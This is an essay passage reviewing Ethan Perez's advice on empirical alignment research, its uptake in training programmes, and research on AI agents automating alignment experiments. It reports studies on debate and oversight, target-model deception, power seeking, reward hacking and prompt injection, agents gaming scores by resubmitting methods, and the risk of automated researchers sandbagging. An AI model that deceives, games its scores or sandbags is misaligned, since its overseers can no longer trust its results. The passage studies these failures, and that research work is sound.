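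MATS gave the post a smaller place. *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum v2* (Filan, 2024) describes five weeks of discussion groups from summer 2024 on topics such as how AI could cause a catastrophe. Perez's post was one of 14 extra readings that fitted no particular week, and fellows received them only after the discussions had ended. It was clearly optional, though a guide to running experiments was never likely to be central to a course on strategy.

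Perez's approach is visible in how MATS runs the stream he belongs to. In *Anthropic*, its listing for mentors from that company, MATS asks for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". Fellows hear project pitches, then spend about a week de-risking and trying out projects before they state their preferences.

MATS as a whole uses different weights from Perez's. Its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives the formula it used to score applicants for empirical research in 2026: 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. This formula puts less emphasis on speed than Perez's weights do, though the categories don't match exactly, since getting an idea to work takes both research skill and technical execution.

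MAIA, a student group at MIT, ran an eight-week introductory reading group called *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). The final week, *Research & Careers in Safety*, is meant to teach participants to prioritise experiments by how much they will learn from them and to design fast experimental loops. The recommended readings include Steinhardt's essay and a 2024 piece by Perez on bottom-up research, which starts from promising results and works towards a problem they might help solve.

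The Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds people to do safety research for four months with mentors from the company, has similar priorities. Anthropic says it cares much more about an applicant's ability to carry out research than about credentials, and it doesn't require a PhD or earlier papers. Perez works at Anthropic, so this could easily be a view he and his colleagues share rather than one taken from his post.

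Reading lists, career guides and interview tips still linked to the post in June 2026, and one reader turned it into flashcards. It is widely recommended, but not quite standard reading. Only LASR Labs clearly treats it as a statement of what a good researcher does.

### A mentee project on debate

John Hughes, one of Perez's MATS mentees in summer 2023, was his co-author on a February 2024 paper about debate, the idea that had first drawn Perez to alignment. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a judge can find the truth by listening to two debaters who know more. Two language models could read a long passage of text, and each argued for a different answer to a question about it. The judge, either a weaker model or a person, had to choose between the answers without reading the passage.

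Model judges chose correctly 76% of the time with a debate, compared with 48% without one. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. The team also made the debaters more persuasive, partly through best-of-N sampling, and found that this helped judges identify the right answer, although it could also have made debaters better at defending false ones.

Best-of-N was a quick substitute for training models to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later did the training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also on a reading task, and judges again became more accurate. The quick method had predicted the result of the slower one, and Perez's order of methods relies on this happening often.

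Results were less encouraging when *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy, but by less than in earlier studies. Debate still helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. When both sides had the same information, it was sometimes better than letting the judge answer alone and sometimes not. Much of the 28-point gain in the original experiment may therefore have come from debaters passing on facts from the hidden text. That is useful, but it doesn't help a judge who already has the facts and can't follow the reasoning.

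Filan summarises an older objection by Beth Barnes about this case, in which one debater makes a long argument and the other says that a step is wrong but can't find which. If both sides do this, the judge has no reliable way to choose. Short debates over a passage of text, where a quotation can settle the matter, hardly test this problem.

### What the outcome data can show

Richards reported in 2024 that 78% of 72 respondents from the first four MATS programmes were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. According to Anthropic, more than 65% of its programme's 200-odd fellows have published work from their fellowship, and more than 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company.

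None of this is good evidence for Perez's advice. The first four MATS programmes ended in summer 2023, before he published the post, and the share of their alumni working in the field was already about as high as the share MATS reports now. Some fellows had heard the advice from him in person by then, but most had other mentors. The two figures also cover different groups, and only 46% of the alumni in the earlier survey replied, probably more often those whose careers had gone well.

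Selection is a bigger problem. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. Many of those 120 would have done well without the programme. They also get a strong mentor, money for computing, colleagues and a well-known name on their CV, all at once. When MATS surveyed alumni in late 2025 about what had made the difference, improved research or technical skill came first with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The improved skill could also have come from a mentor whose methods were nothing like Perez's.

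The ratings that mentors give fellows during the programme come closer to measuring how well people do research. MATS found that a coding test predicted admission fairly well. In randomly chosen pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. This is only weak evidence against giving implementation speed a weight of 45%, because a coding test can't show whether someone can design a minimal experiment, and most people with low scores never got in, which makes any correlation among fellows harder to see.

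The ratings also cannot show whether Perez has the right balance between speed and direction. Mentors score fellows on research execution, subject skill, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four scores mostly rise and fall together. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression influences every score. Everything known about fellows from their applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. MATS thinks much of the rest depends on the project and on how well fellow and mentor suit each other.

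Comparing the lowest-ranked applicants who received offers with the 63 or so on the waiting list would give some evidence of the value of MATS, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of Perez's advice. To measure that, a programme would have to take fellows with similar mentors and projects, randomly assign some to work in Perez's way, and have judges who didn't know the assignments rate the results.

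## Choosing projects, and what changes when AI agents run the experiments, 2024 to 2026

Perez's post doesn't cover how to choose a project, but he described two ways of doing so in the April 2024 interview with Sleight and Balesni. When he works top-down, he starts with a problem he wants to solve and looks for a way to make progress on it. When he works bottom-up, he starts with a technique or result that looks promising, develops it further, and works out along the way what problem it could help with.

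His main example of bottom-up choice is a small project on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as whether it is being trained, tested or used. The topic matters because a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. Perez knew that other researchers cared about it, but he hadn't read much or compared its importance with that of other problems. He had an idea for a question, tried it on some models and got an interesting result. He thinks the value of such a project depends so much on the details that people can hardly judge it until they see a concrete test. After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation, sends the document to people inside and outside Anthropic, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue.

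The sleeper agents project needed more thought at the start. The team wanted to build a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it. They couldn't use experiments to decide which trait was most worth demonstrating, so Perez's colleague Evan Hubinger took a week to think about it.

Many of Perez's projects mix top-down and bottom-up approaches. He chose adversarial robustness top-down, because he expected jailbroken models to do serious harm soon. He then used early results to choose between training the model to resist attacks, monitoring it in use and examining its internals. He favours bottom-up work whenever a new generation of models or a new ability arrives, since nobody has yet tried the easy experiments. He leans towards top-down work when safety problems need solving in a particular order before companies can safely build larger models.

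### Red flags and bad fits

Perez treats an experiment loop longer than a day as a red flag, and a month of work before the first experiment as another. He offers these as defaults and admits that some ideas are good enough to justify the extra time. RLHF may have been one. He guesses that OpenAI's alignment team needed many months of full-time work to get it going. A researcher who applied his red flags strictly would have turned down RLHF, which is now one of the most widely used techniques in the field.

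He finds other problems by writing a two-page proposal that sets out the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. He sends it to people whose judgement he respects, including some at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The most useful criticism at this stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded. If another group is working on something similar, he suggests talking to them for 30 minutes. The groups usually have different aims. If they have the same aims and the other group is ahead, he would join them or do something else.

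He also warns about projects that make some progress but never clearly succeed. Continuing such a project always looks useful, so he compares it with the best alternative he knows of. This comparison led him to drop his main project and work on model-written evaluations.

Perez says his style works badly for some people and topics. Junior researchers who work purely bottom-up will probably do worse unless a mentor gives them a good direction. In well-studied areas such as the robustness of image models, others have already run the easy experiments, so a newcomer needs to read more. Conceptual work, in which he includes AI control and some research on model organisms, gets little from quick tests because the uncertainty isn't about what a model will do. For work meant to persuade policymakers, for example, people who know policymakers give better feedback than an experiment would.

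He still thinks the bottom-up approach is underrated. He has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment, find a strong criticism of every idea, and lose the motivation to try any of them, when they could have tested one in an hour.

### Would someone else have done it?

One commenter on the interview wrote that they would not hold Perez up as an example of choosing good projects. They summarised his method as doing what seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. They expected it to reliably produce papers that people discuss, but to have "basically-zero counterfactual impact", because someone else would probably have done something similar. On this view, such projects add effort to what the field is already doing and don't change how anyone thinks or builds.

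The summary is harsh but close to Perez's own account. When Sleight suggested that the method works for him because he has good intuitions about alignment, Perez said that his intuitions weren't especially strong, and that it helped to be around colleagues who were drawn to interesting problems. He uses a two-page proposal to check whether a project matters and how hard it would be. The conversation with a rival group reveals work that others have already started, but not work they would have started the following month.

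Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He thinks some existing agendas are fairly promising and that too few people are carrying them out, so a fast team could double the amount of good work on one of them. He conceded that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already get more work than they deserve. He also pointed out that he does top-down work, such as sleeper agents.

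Perez suspected that the disagreement was partly about whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. He recommended an essay on credit assignment in research by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers. He values the essay as a framework for judging when a researcher makes more difference by working on ideas or on execution.

"Someone else would have done it" is a weak objection when good ideas are waiting for people to work on them, and a strong one otherwise. Suppose an agenda has 100 obvious experiments left and enough people to run 20 a year. If a new team runs another 20 a year, others would eventually have run most of its experiments, so the commenter is right about each of them individually. But the others can move on to the next experiments, and the list is finished in two and a half years instead of five. If only 20 experiments were left, the new team would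 save six months, and would probably have done more good by looking for the next agenda. Finishing early is also worth very little if the agenda is mistaken.

### Agents that run the loop

AI agents can now do much of that missing labour. A reader asked under *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* whether the advice still held without significant change. Perez had given speed of implementation a weight of 45%, but the reader thought it mattered less now that anyone with an agent could run many experiments quickly. The reader thought the hard part was keeping a sense of direction and recognising the useful findings.

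METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gives some idea of how fast implementation is changing. METR, which evaluates AI models, randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models and allowed up to eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

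In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner took people out of the loop altogether. They assigned Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train each of ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a small open model. Chen did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, the automated alignment researchers, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the scores so far, picked a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results from it. Another model checked the code, and the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions.

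Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, scored from 0 to 1. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is the untrained target's score. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}$, or 30%, while one that closed half of each would get 50%. They threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

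| Failure | What the target model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 14.5 |
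| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | no human ideas |
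| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% | 7.4 |

For comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 82% of the gap, a result Anthropic puts at 20% better than the best human proposal. On power seeking, social bias and reward hacking, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, although only one human idea addressed power seeking.

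But the people each submitted an idea for Chen and colleagues to implement and test, and never saw a result. The agents could try again after every score, and made 163 attempts on deception alone. At Perez's pace of one experiment a night, that would take more than five months. The comparison is mostly between having an experiment loop and not having one, so it supports Perez's case for fast loops at least as well as the quality of the agents' ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either. They also note that the best of about 150 noisy scores will look better than it is. If chance typically moved each score by 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would appear about 5 points too good, which is too little to explain the lead on deception.

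In an earlier study, which Anthropic published in April 2026, the people could iterate. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher, and each method was scored by how much of the performance lost to the weak teaching it recovered. Two researchers recovered 23% in seven days. The agents recovered 97% after another five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. The agents had far more working hours, but anyone with a modest budget can buy those hours at $22 each.

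Chen and colleagues also tested whether the gains extended beyond the benchmarks the agents had worked on. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri's simulated conversations the trained models behaved better on almost every failure. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over. These tests show that the agents did more than fit their methods to the benchmarks, though an untrained model is a weak baseline.

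Of the 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Running many quick tests can produce the same kind of false positive unintentionally. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

### Who set the direction?

Chen and colleagues tested whether human guidance helped by comparing 30 runs that each started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose for themselves. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

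The experiment tested how well agents could choose a method for raising a given score, so it does not show that they no longer need people to choose the direction. People had already chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks. All the runs began with the same survey of human research, though an agent could abandon the human idea after a fair try. The agents' methods stayed close to published work, and on sycophancy 98% of them followed one approach from a 2023 paper. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference.

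The agents could produce more original methods when Chen and colleagues made them discard any that another model judged too familiar. On sycophancy, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, while the human ideas scored 36. The new methods did at least as well as the earlier ones on the benchmarks, but in Petri's conversations the new method for power seeking did much better and the one for sycophancy did worse.

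This makes the commenter's objection stronger than it was in 2024. Trying known methods on a known problem until one works is the kind of project that someone else would have done, and an agent can now do it for about $4 an hour. If agents could run 2,000 experiments like the 100 obvious ones in a year, they would finish those 100 in less than three weeks, and one more fast human would hardly matter. Perez's premise that good agendas lack people still holds where agents can't do the work, or where nobody can tell whether they have done it well.

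### Questions without a scoreboard

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared kinds of research by how easily people can evaluate them. Some work has a number that should go up, and anyone can see whether it did. Most empirical alignment research is more like ordinary science, where people must also judge whether an experiment was a good one and what the result means. Carlsmith thinks this is harder to evaluate but is optimistic about it, because scientists have a good record of settling such questions with further experiments. People can't use experiments to check conceptual research, such as working out what could go wrong with a future system. They can only think and argue about it, and they often go on disagreeing.

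The study by Chen and colleagues clearly belongs to the first kind. The part Carlsmith worries about most is close to the part where Perez had said quick experiments help least. Carlsmith hopes that automating the empirical work will help with the rest, since agents could run many experiments on ways of checking research that people struggle to judge.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are less hopeful in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They worry about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training an agent on human approval teaches it to produce work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes no person would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the purpose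 of the test to the model being tested.

They argue that a set of results can mislead even when each result is sound. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail together is 20%. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but when judging whether a model is safe, people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous one.

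Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research, including deciding which directions are worth pursuing, among these hard-to-check tasks. Project choice is therefore one of the last tasks to hand over to agents based on benchmark results. Their argument holds even if agents don't sabotage research on purpose. Perez co-authored a 2025 Anthropic post about that danger, *Automated researchers can subtly sandbag*. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.

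Tests on less tidy work also show a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Chen's agents, by contrast, kept trying, probably because they got a score after every attempt and a prompt to start again. The gap may close soon, though. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks in November, compared with 65% in October for the leading models in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

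Something similar is happening across science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026), who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They also spent substantial time checking what AI produced. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and many of the scientists need laboratories, which an alignment researcher working on language models does not.

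Checking is a problem for both. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with seven spent implementing and running experiments and three spent choosing questions and checking answers. If agents make the first part ten times faster, the project takes 3.7 weeks, and choosing and checking take up about four fifths of that time. Even faster agents could save only a few more days. The researcher would then gain most from choosing better questions, but the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a tilt towards safer questions.
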